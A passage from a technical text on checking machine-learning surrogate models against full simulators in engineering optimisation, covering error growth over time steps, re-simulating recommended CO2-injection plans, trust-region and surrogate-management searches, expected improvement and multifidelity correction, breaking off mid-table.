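Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, tested a neural network on the NACA 0012, a symmetrical wing section for which good wind-tunnel data exist. The network predicts the coefficients of lift and drag from the angle between the wing and the airflow and the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air. The training data came from simulations at three Reynolds numbers and angles from −10° to 10°.

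Kirsch and colleagues used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and ran tenfold cross-validation three times. The surrogate's root-mean-square error against the simulator was 0.00057 for lift and 0.00022 for drag. Repeated wind-tunnel measurements varied by up to 0.004 for lift and 0.0002 for drag, so the surrogate's error was much smaller than the measurement variation for lift and about equal to it for drag.

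They also trained the network 100 times and compared the predictions at each angle. The largest prediction was nearly always within 10% of the average, and they took the gap between the two as the surrogate's uncertainty. This method resembles an ensemble and misses the same errors. Most of the surrogate's error against the wind-tunnel data came from the simulator.

Predictions at a fourth Reynolds number, between those in the training data, were about as accurate as the rest. Accuracy was worse at the edges of the range, and a search for the highest lift would go to the edge at 10° because lift rises with angle over this range. Kirsch and colleagues had left out larger angles because the flow starts to separate from the wing near 15° and some of the simulations there did not converge. They did not test the surrogate outside its training range. A follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment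 of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, covers a much larger range of conditions and compares accuracy near the edges with accuracy further inside.

A modest number of simulations can cover the whole range of two inputs. This is not feasible for a wing with 38 inputs, so the good result between training points is encouraging only for problems with few inputs.

### Errors that grow over time steps

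Many reservoir surrogates predict one time step at a time and take their own output as the next input. Such a surrogate can leave its training distribution even on an ordinary plan, because its small errors produce pressures and saturations that no simulator run contained.

Etienam and colleagues study this on a model of Norne, an oil and gas field off Norway, with 113,344 cells, 35 wells and 30 time steps covering 3,298 days. Suppose the surrogate adds an error of at most ε at each step, and multiplies any error already in its input by at most L. The error δ then obeys

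δₙ₊₁ ≤ L·δₙ + ε

and, starting from zero, after n steps it is at most

δₙ ≤ ε (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

or nε if L = 1. With an error of 0.3% per step, the limits are:

| L | After 12 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| 1.15 | 8.7% | 130% |

A test on single steps would give the same 0.3% in every row. Error bars calibrated on single steps would be just as misleading, so the engineer has to test complete runs and report the error at each date.

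Etienam and colleagues compared two neural operators on complete runs. They trained one to predict single steps from the simulator's own states. They trained the other on its own earlier predictions, with a penalty for violating the flow equations. These are the R² values they report:

| Output | Trained on single steps (low point) | Trained on its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Oil saturation | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
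| Gas saturation | 0.38 | above 0.90 |
| Pressure | 0.72 | about 0.80 |
| Water saturation | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.78 |

The gas prediction collapsed at around day 1,250. Gas moves as a sharp front, and a small error in the front's position can grow.

The formula explains this pattern better than it explains the size of the collapse. Etienam and colleagues estimate L at 1.15 for gas and calculate an error of about 12% after 12 steps, although their formula gives 8.7%. An R² of 0.38 means the error was 79% of the spread between runs. An 8.7% error would match that only if the gas maps differed from run to run by about a tenth of their size, which the paper does not show. The comparison changes the training method and adds the physics penalty at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

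A more basic problem is that the scores may not come from held-out runs. Etienam and colleagues do not state how many simulator runs they used, and their formula for R² sums over the same number of runs as the training set. The scores also cover only the pressure and saturation maps. The network predicts well production too, which largely determines the income from a plan, but Etienam and colleagues do not report how accurate those predictions are.

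### Surrogates built by language-model agents

*AUTOSURROGATE* (Liu and Wang, 2026) automates surrogate building with four agents based on a large language model. The agents inspect the simulation data, choose a type of neural network, train it and write a report. The user can set the acceptance criterion in a sentence of plain English.

Their test case is a carbon dioxide store with one well that injects 1 million tonnes a year for 30 years. They simulated 1,000 maps of the rock, using 700 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 200 for testing. For saturation, they asked for an R² above 0.95. The agents' first network scored 0.9479 on the 200 test runs, and further training did not help. The agents then switched to another type of network, searched for new settings and reached 0.9532. The best of eight networks trained with standard settings scored 0.9359.

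The improvement over those networks is substantial, but the test runs no longer provided an independent test because the agents used them to decide whether to continue, and stopped once the score passed the target. The resulting bias is probably small for saturation, where the agents tried only two networks. It could be larger for pressure, where one search went through ten rounds and six types of network, and the best published score, 0.9976, is the highest of three complete attempts. Withholding another 100 runs from the agents until the end would remove this bias.

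The R² target of 0.95 is also less strict than it sounds. More than 99% of the saturation values are close to zero, so the average is tiny, and the target allows an error of about 22% of the saturation field's overall magnitude. The accepted surrogate had an error of 21%, mostly at the edges of the carbon dioxide plume. An operator who has to keep the plume away from an old well needs accurate predictions of those edges.

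The pressure error was much smaller, at 0.04 MPa for a single attempt, but this is an average over all cells and dates. One of the comparison networks had an R² of 0.986 for pressure and still made obvious errors near the injection well in one example. Pressure is usually highest there, so an operator most needs accurate predictions in that area.

None of the acceptance criteria measures whether the surrogate leads to good decisions. Liu and Wang keep the well's position and injection rate fixed, so there are no alternative plans for their surrogate to rank. They call the result "deployment-ready", which is reasonable for predicting how one fixed plan performs on different maps of the rock. To approve a surrogate for choosing injection rates, the agents would need training runs with varying rates and a criterion that tests the choice. For example, they could simulate 50 plans they have never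 used and require the surrogate's top-ranked plan to be worth within 0.5% of the best. At two hours a run on a single map of the rock, those simulations would take about four days.

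## Running the recommended plan in the simulator

Tests on other plans give only indirect evidence of how well the surrogate predicts the plan that a search returns. Running that plan in the simulator measures the error directly, and in the running example this takes two hours. Once the operator has the simulator's value and peak pressure for a plan, they no longer need the surrogate's predictions for it. Ma and Zhao generalize this into a rule that predictions may be used to choose which candidates to try, but every conclusion about a candidate must be based on true evaluations. They prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste evaluations but cannot invalidate the conclusions. They also construct a search that treats predictions as measurements and always certifies the worse of two candidates.

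### The steps

1. Write down the smallest gain over the current plan that would justify a change, every limit the plan must respect, and the surrogate error that would trigger a refit.
2. Draw up a shortlist of plans that score well on the surrogate but differ from one another.
3. Run the shortlisted plans and the current plan in the simulator, with the same map of the rock and the same settings.
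4. Compare the surrogate with the simulator on value, on every constraint and over time.
5. Run the best surviving plan and the current plan on several geological realisations that the search did not use.
6. Accept the plan, reject it and try the next, or refit the surrogate and search again.

Simulating a shortlist is worth the extra runs because the surrogate's top-ranked plan is often not the best of its leading plans. In the running example, taking the top plan gives an expected loss of 1.2% of the average plan's value, compared with the best plan available. Simulating the top two and keeping the better one cuts this loss to about 0.6%, and simulating the top five cuts it to about 0.2%. The four extra runs take eight hours and gain about 1%, or $5 million. If the surrogate's errors behave as assumed, further runs could gain at most the remaining 0.2%.

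Limits are another reason to simulate a longer list of plans. A plan that a search has pushed up to the pressure limit has about an even chance of exceeding it in the simulator. If the errors of five such plans were independent, the chance that all five fail would be only 3%, but near-copies of one plan tend to fail together. In *WingBench*, 26% of the wings that Yang and colleagues simulated from the surrogate-only searches at the middle lift target gave valid results. If failures had been independent, fewer than one in 10,000 lists of 32 wings would have contained no valid wing, but six of the ten lists contained none.

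To get a varied shortlist, the operator can take the plan with the highest prediction, drop every plan that closely resembles it, and repeat. The operator can also run the search several times. In *Graph Network Surrogate Model for Optimizing the Placement of Horizontal Injection Wells*, Tang and Durlofsky (2024) ran six searches for the best positions of four carbon dioxide wells, then simulated the layout from each search. The best layout met the limits on well pressure and on gas leaving the aquifer, although the simulated plume was slightly larger than the surrogate had predicted.

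The current plan should be run in the simulator alongside the recommended one, because the decision depends on how much the recommended plan improves on it, and the surrogate may be wrong about both. Subtracting one simulator result from the other also cancels any error they share.

Comparing results over time can reveal errors that a single total hides. A surrogate might overstate injection in the first decade and understate it in the second, so that the errors cancel in the total. They may not cancel for a similar plan. A predicted curve can also have the right general shape and still be too inaccurate. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of inductors for microchips, shows simulated curves that resemble the predicted ones but have peaks shifted enough to miss the target, even though the surrogate did well on held-out data.

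### A worked example

Suppose the storage operator requires a new plan to beat the current one by at least 2% of the average plan's value and to keep peak pressure at or below 27.0 MPa. The operator will refit the surrogate if it overrates any shortlisted plan by more than 6%. Because of the selection effect, a plan that the surrogate rates 17.5% above average should turn out about 2.4% worse than predicted, with a standard deviation of 1.9%, so a shortfall above 6% would suggest that the surrogate is less accurate here than it was in testing.

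The surrogate's third-ranked plan was nearly a copy of the second, and the operator skipped several others for the same reason. These are the invented results on one map of the rock, with values relative to the average plan:

| Plan (surrogate's rank) | Predicted value | Simulated value | Predicted peak pressure (MPa) | Simulated peak pressure (MPa) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | +6.8% | +6.0% | 25.1 | 25.3 | yes |
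| A (1) | +17.5% | +14.9% | 26.9 | 27.4 | no |
| B (2) | +15.8% | +12.1% | 26.6 | 26.4 | yes |
| C (4) | +14.5% | +13.6% | 26.3 | 26.5 | yes |
| D (7) | +13.3% | +14.2% | 26.8 | 27.2 | no |
| E (12) | +12.2% | +10.0% | 25.9 | 26.2 | yes |

The surrogate predicted that plan A would gain 10.7% over the current plan. In the simulator it gains 8.9% and exceeds the pressure limit, so the operator rejects it. Plan C, the most valuable plan that stays within the limit, gains 7.6%, or $38 million.

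The operator might try to bring plan A within the pressure limit by injecting less. If the limit corresponds to a 10 MPa rise from injection, as assumed earlier, cutting every rate by 5% would lower the peak to about 26.9 MPa. But if the plan's value also fell by 5%, it would be only about 9% above average, which is worse than plan C. Moving some injection from the well with the highest pressure to another well might keep more of the value. Either change creates a new plan, which needs its own simulator run.

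The surrogate does fairly well, overrating the five shortlisted plans by 1.7% on average, close to the 2.0% that the selection effect would produce. The operator therefore has a reason to reject plan A, but not to refit the surrogate.

### Accepting, rejecting and refitting

The operator should judge the plan on the simulator's results alone, so a plan can pass even if the surrogate's predictions for it were badly wrong. But if the surrogate is wrong about the plans it ranks highest, the search has probably focused on the wrong plans. This applies to underestimates too. If a plan performs 5% better than predicted, the operator can accept it, but there may be even better plans nearby that the surrogate also underestimates.

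When every plan on the shortlist fails, working further down the same list may not help. Yang and colleagues tested a method that used each simulator result to choose which wing on a fixed list to simulate next. Of its wings, 27% were valid at the middle lift target and 35% at the high one, about the same as simulating them in order of predicted score. Another method used the results to propose new wings, and 77% of its wings were valid at both targets, but only 4% were valid at the low target. The two methods also spread their surrogate calls differently, so how they used the simulator results may not explain the whole difference.

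The operator also needs a rule for runs that crash. A sensible one is to retry once with different numerical settings, and to reject the plan if the second run also crashes.

A refitted surrogate needs checking before it replaces the old one. In *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization*, Abubakar, Assabil and colleagues (2026) use surrogates to plan solar power on a local electricity grid. They keep an update only if it passes three tests: its prediction error, how often it labels an unsafe design safe, and how well its decisions agree with the simulator's. Otherwise they restore the previous surrogate. These tests are useful because new training runs can lower the average error while worsening predictions near a limit.

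### Repeating the check on other maps of the rock

The table shows only that plan C works on one map of the rock. The search may also have fitted the plan to peculiarities of the maps it used, so the operator should test it on new ones. *A two-stage stochastic programming framework for oil and gas exploration well portfolio* (2026) similarly re-evaluates its choices of exploration wells on scenarios not used in the optimisation.

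The number of realisations needed depends on what the operator wants to show. If plan C stays within the pressure limit on all 29 randomly drawn realisations, the operator can be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 90% of all such realisations. With one failure, the same conclusion requires 46 realisations. At two hours each, 29 runs take 58 hours one after another, or two hours on 29 machines.

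This calculation is for one plan. If the operator tests five plans and accepts any that passes, there are up to five chances of accepting an unsafe one. Keeping the total risk at 5% then requires testing each plan on 44 realisations with no failures. It takes fewer simulator runs to choose a finalist using one or a few realisations, then test only that plan on fresh ones.

Abubakar and colleagues had a much faster simulator, so they could run more simulations. They tested 80 designs on 500 new combinations of weather and electricity demand. All 80 met the requirement of 95% confidence that a design was safe in at least 90% of cases. The design they chose was safe in 98.2% of the 500 cases, giving a lower bound of 96.9%.

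The same runs show how much plan C's gain over the current plan varies from map to map. If the standard deviation is 3%, the average gain over 29 maps has a standard error of about 0.6%, which is small compared with a gain of 7.6%. The 12-step method in *Model-based decision analysis applied to petroleum field development and management* (Schiozer, dos Santos and colleagues, 2019) includes representative models, a few models that stand in for the full set. Using them saves runs, but the standard error calculation no longer applies because it assumes the maps are drawn at random.

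New field data can also make an old check obsolete. Kim and Durlofsky (2022), in *Convolutional-Recurrent Neural Network Proxy for Robust Optimization and Closed-Loop Reservoir Management*, update 20 geological realisations as an oil field produces, and retrain their surrogate after each of four updates. A plan that passed the check with the earlier realisations needs another simulator run with the updated ones.

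### Re-running optimised well schedules

*Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour, 2026) reports this kind of check for an oil well in fractured rock. Lowering the pressure in the well draws oil in faster, but it also lets the surrounding stress squeeze the fractures and pores, which reduces later production. The engineer has to choose about 20 pressures, one for each control step. The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the total oil produced from these pressures. It was typically trained on 50 to 150 simulator runs.

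Valiyev and colleagues searched the surrogate from several starting schedules and simulated the schedules at the beginning and end of each search. The surrogate's error was below 2% at the starting schedules and below 5% at the optimised ones. They also compared four ways of generating the training schedules:

| Training schedules | Match with the schedules met during the search | Error at starting schedules | Error at optimised schedules |
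|---|---|---|---|
| Straight decline plus noise | partly outside the training data | about 1–3% | above 5% |
| Never increasing | often outside | about 2–5% | above 5% |
| Piecewise | mostly inside | below 2% | below 5% |
| Combination of types | fully inside | below 2% | below 5% |

The first method looks almost as good as the last two at the starting schedules. Its weakness appears only at the schedules the search returned, so a test on the starting schedules alone would have given little warning of it.

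"Below 5%" is only an upper bound. The typical error could be 1% or 4%, and the bound does not show whether the surrogate tended to overrate its own schedules. Valiyev and colleagues name three cases, X1, X2 and X6, where searching the surrogate and searching the simulator gave results that differed more than in the other cases. They mainly blame schedules near or beyond the edge of the training data. In X2, the surrogate search also ended at a different local optimum. They do not give separate errors for these cases or state how many starting schedules they tried, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. These cases also fit poorly with the table's description of the combined method as fully inside the training data.

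A 5% error matters more when the gain from optimisation is small. It is unlikely to change the decision if a new schedule raises production by 30%, but it could account for the entire gain if the increase is 4%. The storage operator's leading plans differ by a few percent, so the operator could use a surrogate with this error to shortlist plans but not to choose the best one.

The check is also easier to pass than the storage operator's. The engineer sets the well pressures directly, so the search can enforce the limits on them exactly. At the storage site, the simulator computes the peak pressure, and the surrogate's estimate of it can be wrong.

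### Good plans that never reach the simulator

Re-running a plan in the simulator shows whether the surrogate overestimated it. A plan that the surrogate underestimates never makes the shortlist, so nobody finds out that it was better. Refitting the surrogate to the shortlisted runs does little about this, because the new data come from regions where its predictions were too high.

Abubakar and colleagues trained two neural networks on the same data, one with an added penalty for breaking physical rules. The networks had almost equal errors on held-out data, at 0.351 and 0.353 on a normalised scale. The researchers then used each network to guide a separate search and evaluated the resulting designs in the simulator. The network without the penalty had wrongly labelled 55.6% of its designs unsafe, compared with 6.6% for the network with the penalty.

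Neither network labelled an unsafe design safe, so checking only the designs they approved would have found no safety errors. But for each of the ordinary network's 72 designs, the other search found one that was at least as good on both solar output and electrical losses, and better on one of them. Abubakar and colleagues caught the problem because they also simulated designs that the networks had rejected. They had also decided in advance to require 60% agreement with the simulator, and the ordinary network reached only 44.4%.

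Ma and Zhao saw a similar effect when they gave a search a deliberately biased surrogate but let it recommend only candidates for which it had real results. Its recommendations were still worse than those of a random search for most of the 340-evaluation budget.

No check that takes little computation removes this problem entirely. Ma and Zhao prove that if the candidates on a fixed list have nothing in common, showing that one is the best requires a true evaluation of every candidate, whatever the surrogate predicts. Injection plans have a lot in common, so the result does not strictly apply to them. But it is a good reason for the operator to claim only that plan C beats the current plan by the required margin, which two runs can show on a given map, and not that it is the best of the 1,000.

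The operator can still look for missed plans in several ways. The simplest is to simulate some random plans from outside the shortlist. If none of 20 random plans beats plan C, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all plans do. This test would reveal a surrogate that underrates a large share of the candidates, but it is a poor way to find a rare good plan. In the running example, only about three plans in 1,000 beat plan C, so 20 random runs would find one about 6% of the time.

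It is more useful to simulate plans that the surrogate rejected by a small margin. If the surrogate predicts that a valuable plan will be 0.3 MPa above the limit, with an error of 0.5 MPa, the plan has about a 27% chance of being within the limit. Abubakar and colleagues divide their new simulator runs similarly. In one round they requested 30 runs for the leading designs, 45 for designs near a limit and 45 for designs on which two separately trained networks disagreed.

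The operator can also favour plans whose predictions are uncertain. *A Surrogate-Augmented Symbolic CFD-Driven Training Framework for Accelerating Multi-objective Physical Model Development* (2025) considers choosing candidates by expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate might beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best simulated plan is worth 14% more than average. A plan predicted at 14.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has an expected improvement of 0.54%. A plan predicted at 13%, with a standard deviation of 3%, has an expected improvement of 0.76%, so it is the better choice to simulate by this measure. However, the standard deviation also comes from the surrogate, and it may be too small for a plan whose value the surrogate underestimates.

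*A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) recommends simulating a few of the top-ranked car shapes, along with any for which the surrogate has low confidence or that lie outside its usual range.

A short search on the simulator, starting from the recommended plan, can find nearby improvements that the surrogate missed. Valiyev and colleagues propose this to shorten a simulator search that would otherwise take about 500 runs. For a schedule with five adjustable numbers, estimating all the slopes takes six runs, or 12 hours, and each trial step takes another two hours. The search can be smaller still if the surrogate is used to set most of the variables. *Well control optimization using a two-step surrogate treatment* (2019) first uses a simple model to decide how to divide the flow between wells, then runs the full simulator over one remaining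 variable and keeps the best result. A local search will not find a better plan in a distant region that the surrogate has ruled out, so it is still useful to run the simulator on plans chosen at random or where the surrogate is uncertain.

### When even one run costs too much

An operator who has run the simulator 100 times to train the surrogate can usually run it once more to check the plan, and it makes sense to reserve time for that check before using the rest for training. The check is difficult when someone else built the surrogate and the operator has no access to the simulator, or when a decision has to be made in seconds.

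The operator could choose the best plan among the training runs, since their simulator results already exist. If the 100 training plans resemble the 1,000 candidates, the best of them will be worth about 12.5% more than average. The plan the surrogate ranks highest would be worth about 15% more than average, but its pressure would be unknown. Giving up 2.5%, or $12.5 million, for a known result may be worthwhile if breaking the pressure limit would be dangerous. The best training plan that stays within the limit may be worth somewhat less than the best overall.

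Running the plan in a coarser simulator is a partial check. It can show that wells reach their pressure limit at high rates, even if its exact pressures are wrong. Running a few training plans on the coarse grid beforehand shows how much its results usually differ from the full simulator's. The check is weakest for effects that the coarse grid smooths out, such as a pressure peak close to a well.

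Without a simulator run, the operator can keep the plan close to the training data and leave a larger margin below the pressure limit than the 0.82 MPa calculated earlier. The operator can also start at a lower injection rate and raise it in steps while measuring the pressure. This stepwise approach works for injection rates, which are easy to reduce, but not for well locations, because a drilled well cannot be moved.

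## Alternating between surrogate and simulator during the search

An operator who runs the simulator only after the search ends may find that the search explored the wrong region. In *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998) call this common practice a "one-shot approach" and ask what the engineer should do if the resulting plan isn't good enough. One answer is to run the simulator throughout the search and use each result to correct the surrogate or to limit how far the search moves next. Engineers call these extra runs infill runs.

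### Trust regions

In a trust-region search, the engineer relies on the surrogate only within a certain distance of the current plan, and adjusts that distance based on how accurate the surrogate's latest prediction was. Mathematicians developed the method for simple quadratic approximations. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) extended it to surrogates of any kind.

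Let f(x) be the simulator's cost for plan x, which the search tries to minimise, and a(x) the surrogate's prediction of it. At the current plan xₖ the surrogate must match the simulator in two ways:

a(xₖ) = f(xₖ) and ∇a(xₖ) = ∇f(xₖ)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Run the simulator at the current plan to get its cost and gradient, and adjust the surrogate to match both.
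2. Search the surrogate for the step s that lowers the predicted cost most, without going further than the radius Δ.
3. Run the simulator at the new plan and compute r, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement.
4. Move to the new plan if its simulated cost is lower. Otherwise stay at the current one.
5. Enlarge the radius if r is above 0.75, shrink it if r is below 0.10, and otherwise leave it alone.

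The ratio is

r = [f(xₖ) − f(xₖ + s)] / [f(xₖ) − a(xₖ + s)]

and 0.10 and 0.75 are typical thresholds. Suppose the current plan costs 100 and the surrogate predicts 90 for the new one:

| Simulated cost of new plan | Actual improvement | r | Decision | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 9 | 0.9 | accept | larger, for example doubled |
| 98 | 2 | 0.2 | accept | unchanged |
| 101 | −1 | −0.1 | reject | smaller, for example halved |

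Accepting a plan and changing the radius are separate decisions. If the simulator returned 99.5, r would be 0.05, so the search would accept the new plan but shrink the radius for the next step.

Shrinking the radius works because it reduces the surrogate's error faster than it reduces the predicted improvement. When the surrogate matches the simulator's value and gradient at the current plan, its error grows roughly with the square of the distance from that plan, while the predicted improvement grows in proportion to the distance. In the third case, the surrogate predicted an improvement of 10 and was wrong by 11. At half the distance, it would predict an improvement of about 5 and be wrong by about 2.75. The simulated cost would then be about 97.75 and r about 0.45, so the search would accept the plan.

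If the surrogate matched the simulator's value at the current plan but not its gradient, a shorter step might not help. Suppose the surrogate predicts that the cost falls by 10 per unit of distance when it actually rises by 1. Then r is −0.1 at every radius, and the search keeps shrinking its steps until it stalls at a plan it could have improved by moving in another direction.

After a rejected step, the search looks for a new best step within the smaller radius. Shortening the old step would be simpler but less reliable. The search on the surrogate may have changed direction several times before reaching its end point, so moving straight from the current plan toward that point may at first make the objective worse.

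Alexandrov and colleagues show that the simulator's gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero as the search continues. In practice, the search usually approaches a local optimum of the simulator's problem, where no small change improves the plan. The result requires a smooth objective with a lower bound, surrogates with limited curvature, and steps that achieve at least a fixed share of the improvement predicted for a step straight downhill. Mathematicians call this "global convergence" because it holds from any starting plan, but the search may still miss a much better plan elsewhere.

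A more practical guarantee for the operator is that, however early the search stops, the final plan is at least as good in the simulator as the first one, because the search accepts a plan only if the simulator shows an improvement. The operator also already has the final plan's simulated cost, so the final check on that map of the rock is complete.

Numerical noise weakens both guarantees. If small changes to the inputs make the simulated cost jump by 0.5, a predicted improvement of 0.5 is too small to give a meaningful r. The operator should stop shrinking the radius before the predicted improvements get that small.

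The basic method does not account for limits such as a maximum pressure. Alexandrov extends it by taking each step in two parts, first towards satisfying the limits and then towards a lower cost. The surrogate must match the simulator's values and gradients for the limits as well as for the cost. The score for the whole step is the cost plus a penalty for any violation. If the penalty is 100 times the square of the excess pressure in megapascals, a plan that lowers the cost from 100 to 91 but exceeds the limit by 0.4 MPa scores 91 + 16 = 107, so the search rejects it.

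### Matching a neural network to the simulator

An ordinary neural network doesn't meet the matching conditions. Training reduces its average error over all the runs, so the network usually misses the simulator's value at any particular plan by a small amount. Ordinary training also doesn't directly control the slopes. Suppose the network's error is a ripple that never exceeds 0.1% of a plan's value but repeats with every 1% change in the injection rate. The network's slope can then be wrong by as much as 0.6% of the value per 1% change in the rate, so it may have the wrong sign if the true slope is 0.3%.

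*Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (2025) notes that a surrogate with small output errors often predicts the objective accurately, but its optimum can still be far from the true one. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) adds that wrong derivatives can create false local optima. If the true cost has an upward curvature of at least c in every direction, the distance between the two optima is at most the surrogate's gradient error at its own optimum, divided by c. This extends the earlier calculation for a single injection rate to any number of inputs.

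One remedy is to train the network on the simulator's derivatives as well as its values. This should make the slopes more accurate, but it doesn't make them exact at the current plan. Alexandrov and colleagues note that a version of the trust-region method can work with inexact gradients. However, the error has to be small relative to the gradient, which is hard near an optimum, where the gradient approaches zero.

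The engineer can instead correct the network at each new plan. If ŷ is the network's prediction, the corrected surrogate is

a(x) = ŷ(x) + [f(xₖ) − ŷ(xₖ)] + [∇f(xₖ) − ∇ŷ(xₖ)]·(x − xₖ)

Suppose that at the current plan the simulator gives a cost of 100 that falls by 3 per unit of an input, while the network gives a cost of 98 that falls by 1. The correction adds 2 to the network's prediction and subtracts 2 for every unit the input increases from its current value. The corrected surrogate matches the simulator's value and slope at the current plan and keeps the network's curvature. Alexandrov and colleagues describe a similar correction that multiplies the prediction by a factor instead of adding to it.

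Both corrections require the simulator's gradient. Some simulators have an adjoint solver, which computes all the slopes in roughly the time of one extra run. Without one, the engineer has to repeat the slope test described earlier at every new plan, changing each input separately.

*Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) uses a trust region to manage a learned model backed by a slower projection-based one. Computing an error bound for the learned model's predictions would take away much of its speed advantage, so the paper defines the trust region in a way that avoids this computation. This also helps the search avoid rebuilding the projection-based model when only the learned model is inaccurate.

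By contrast, *Employing Deep Neural Operators for PDE control by decoupling training and optimization* (2025) optimises on a trained network without repeatedly running the numerical solver. It adds a penalty for violating the governing equations and relies on the violation staying small throughout the search. This is useful when the solver is too slow to call often. But a small violation doesn't directly show the error in the predicted objective, which a trust-region search measures at every step.

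### The surrogate management framework

Many simulators provide no gradients, and some fail on plans that look perfectly reasonable. Booker and colleagues designed the surrogate management framework for these cases. The search considers only plans on a mesh, which is a grid of allowed input values. Each round has a search step and, if that fails, a poll step:

1. Search: use the surrogate in any way to choose one or more new plans on the mesh, and simulate them. Move to one that improves on the current plan, if there is one. Refit the surrogate to the new results.
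2. Poll: if the search step finds no improvement, simulate the current plan's neighbours on the mesh, one step up and one step down in each input. Move to a neighbour that is better. If none is better, halve the mesh spacing.

The poll step provides the guarantee. Unless the current plan is already a local optimum or another point where the slope is zero, the cost falls in at least one of the polled directions, and polling on a fine enough mesh will find the improvement. Booker and colleagues prove that the plans have a limit point of this kind if the simulator's cost is smooth and the only limits on the inputs are upper and lower bounds. The proof assumes nothing about the surrogate's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even if a bad surrogate wastes simulator runs.

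A failed poll takes between n and 2n simulator runs for n inputs. This is at most 10 runs, or 20 hours, for the storage operator's five inputs, but up to 76 runs for a wing with 38 inputs. The surrogate can save runs in a successful poll if the engineer simulates the neighbours from best to worst predicted result and stops at the first improvement.

Booker and colleagues tested the framework on a helicopter rotor blade, trying to reduce the vibration reaching the rotor hub. The problem had 31 inputs, including masses and stiffnesses along the blade. One run took about 20 minutes, and in some experiments 60% of the runs failed. The framework treats a failed run as infinitely bad, so the search moves on. The team also used the surrogate to choose three plans at a time. At a 60% failure rate, at least one of the three would run successfully 78% of the time if failures were independent.

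The framework found blades that vibrated appreciably less than those found by a genetic algorithm or a direct search without a surrogate, and it used far fewer runs. The count excludes 97 failed attempts made while building the first surrogate, but including them would not change the ranking much on a scale of up to 2,000 runs. Because failures were frequent, the proof, which assumes a smooth objective function, doesn't strictly cover this test.

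Booker and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been easier than it looked. A rival method found the lowest vibration of all when the team left its inputs unscaled. Without scaling, the method barely changed the inputs with large numerical values. Those inputs happened to have little effect on vibration, so the method was in effect solving a smaller problem.

*A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* later combined the two approaches. It allows any surrogate or rule of thumb in the search step and retains the convergence guarantee by using derivative-free trust-region steps.

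### Expected improvement

Trust regions and polling improve the current plan but may never reach a better one in a distant region. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, address this by choosing each infill run for its expected improvement, the measure introduced earlier for finding plans that a surrogate underrates. The measure predates their paper, and *Efficient Global Optimization (EGO)*, from the documentation for the SMT software package, traces it to Mockus and colleagues in the former Soviet Union.

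The engineer fits a Gaussian process to some initial runs, simulates the plan with the highest expected improvement, refits, and repeats. If the Gaussian process predicts a value μ with standard deviation σ, and f* is the best simulated value so far, then

EI = (μ − f*)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

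Suppose the best simulated plan is plan C from the earlier example, worth 13.6% more than average. The operator is considering plan P, predicted at 14.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4%, and plan Q, predicted at 12.6% with a standard deviation of 2.0%. The expected improvement is 0.43% for P and 0.40% for Q, so the operator simulates P and finds it is worth 14.1%. Plans very similar to P now have little uncertainty, so one predicted at 14.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1% has an expected improvement of only 0.04%. Q's expected improvement is still 0.26%, even though the value to beat has risen to 14.1%, so the operator simulates Q next.

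Alternating between the surrogate and the simulator lets the search leave a good region once there is little more to learn there. It also lets the operator stop when the highest expected improvement no longer justifies another simulator run.

When plans must stay within a pressure limit, the usual approach is to multiply each plan's expected improvement by the probability that it stays within the limit. If that probability were 50% for P and 90% for Q at the start, their scores would be 0.22% and 0.36%, and Q would be simulated first.

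*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes this family of methods as a search for a global optimum that needs no derivatives. The search eventually finds that optimum if the engineer fixes the Gaussian process's settings in advance and they suit the true function. But in practice engineers estimate the settings from the runs, and Adam Bull proved in 2011 that with standard estimates the search may never find the optimum. As with AK-MCS, error bars that are too narrow between the runs can make the search miss a region. Occasional runs at random plans protect against this.

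The method also becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, and a common rule of thumb is a limit of about 20 inputs. Beyond that, engineers often choose infill runs by simpler rules, such as the split Abubakar and colleagues used in their solar-power study.

### Correcting a coarse simulator

Engineers can also start with a coarse version of the simulator and train a model to predict only its error. This is called multifidelity correction. The physics in the coarse version already accounts for much of the difference between plans, so the correction needs fewer training runs than a surrogate built from scratch.

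Tang and Durlofsky (2021), in *Use of low-fidelity models with machine-learning error correction for well placement optimization*, did this for oil wells. Their detailed model has 108,000 cells and the coarse one has 1,000. For each set of well positions u, they write

NPV_detailed(u) = NPV_coarse(u) + e(u)

and train two kinds of decision-tree model to predict the error e from properties of the rock and the flow near each well. They use the average of the two predictions.

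The choice of training runs is the most useful part of the method. Tang and Durlofsky first ran 25 searches on the uncorrected coarse model, which produced about 75,000 plans for where to place wells. They sorted these into 100 or 150 clusters, picked one high-value plan from each, and ran the detailed model only on those plans. As a result, the training data resembled the good plans that a search would visit. They also tried retraining the correction during the search and switching to the detailed model when the correction lost accuracy, but training on the selected plans beforehand worked best.

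They then ran 25 searches on the corrected model and simulated the best plan from each in detail:

| | Four wells | Eight wells |
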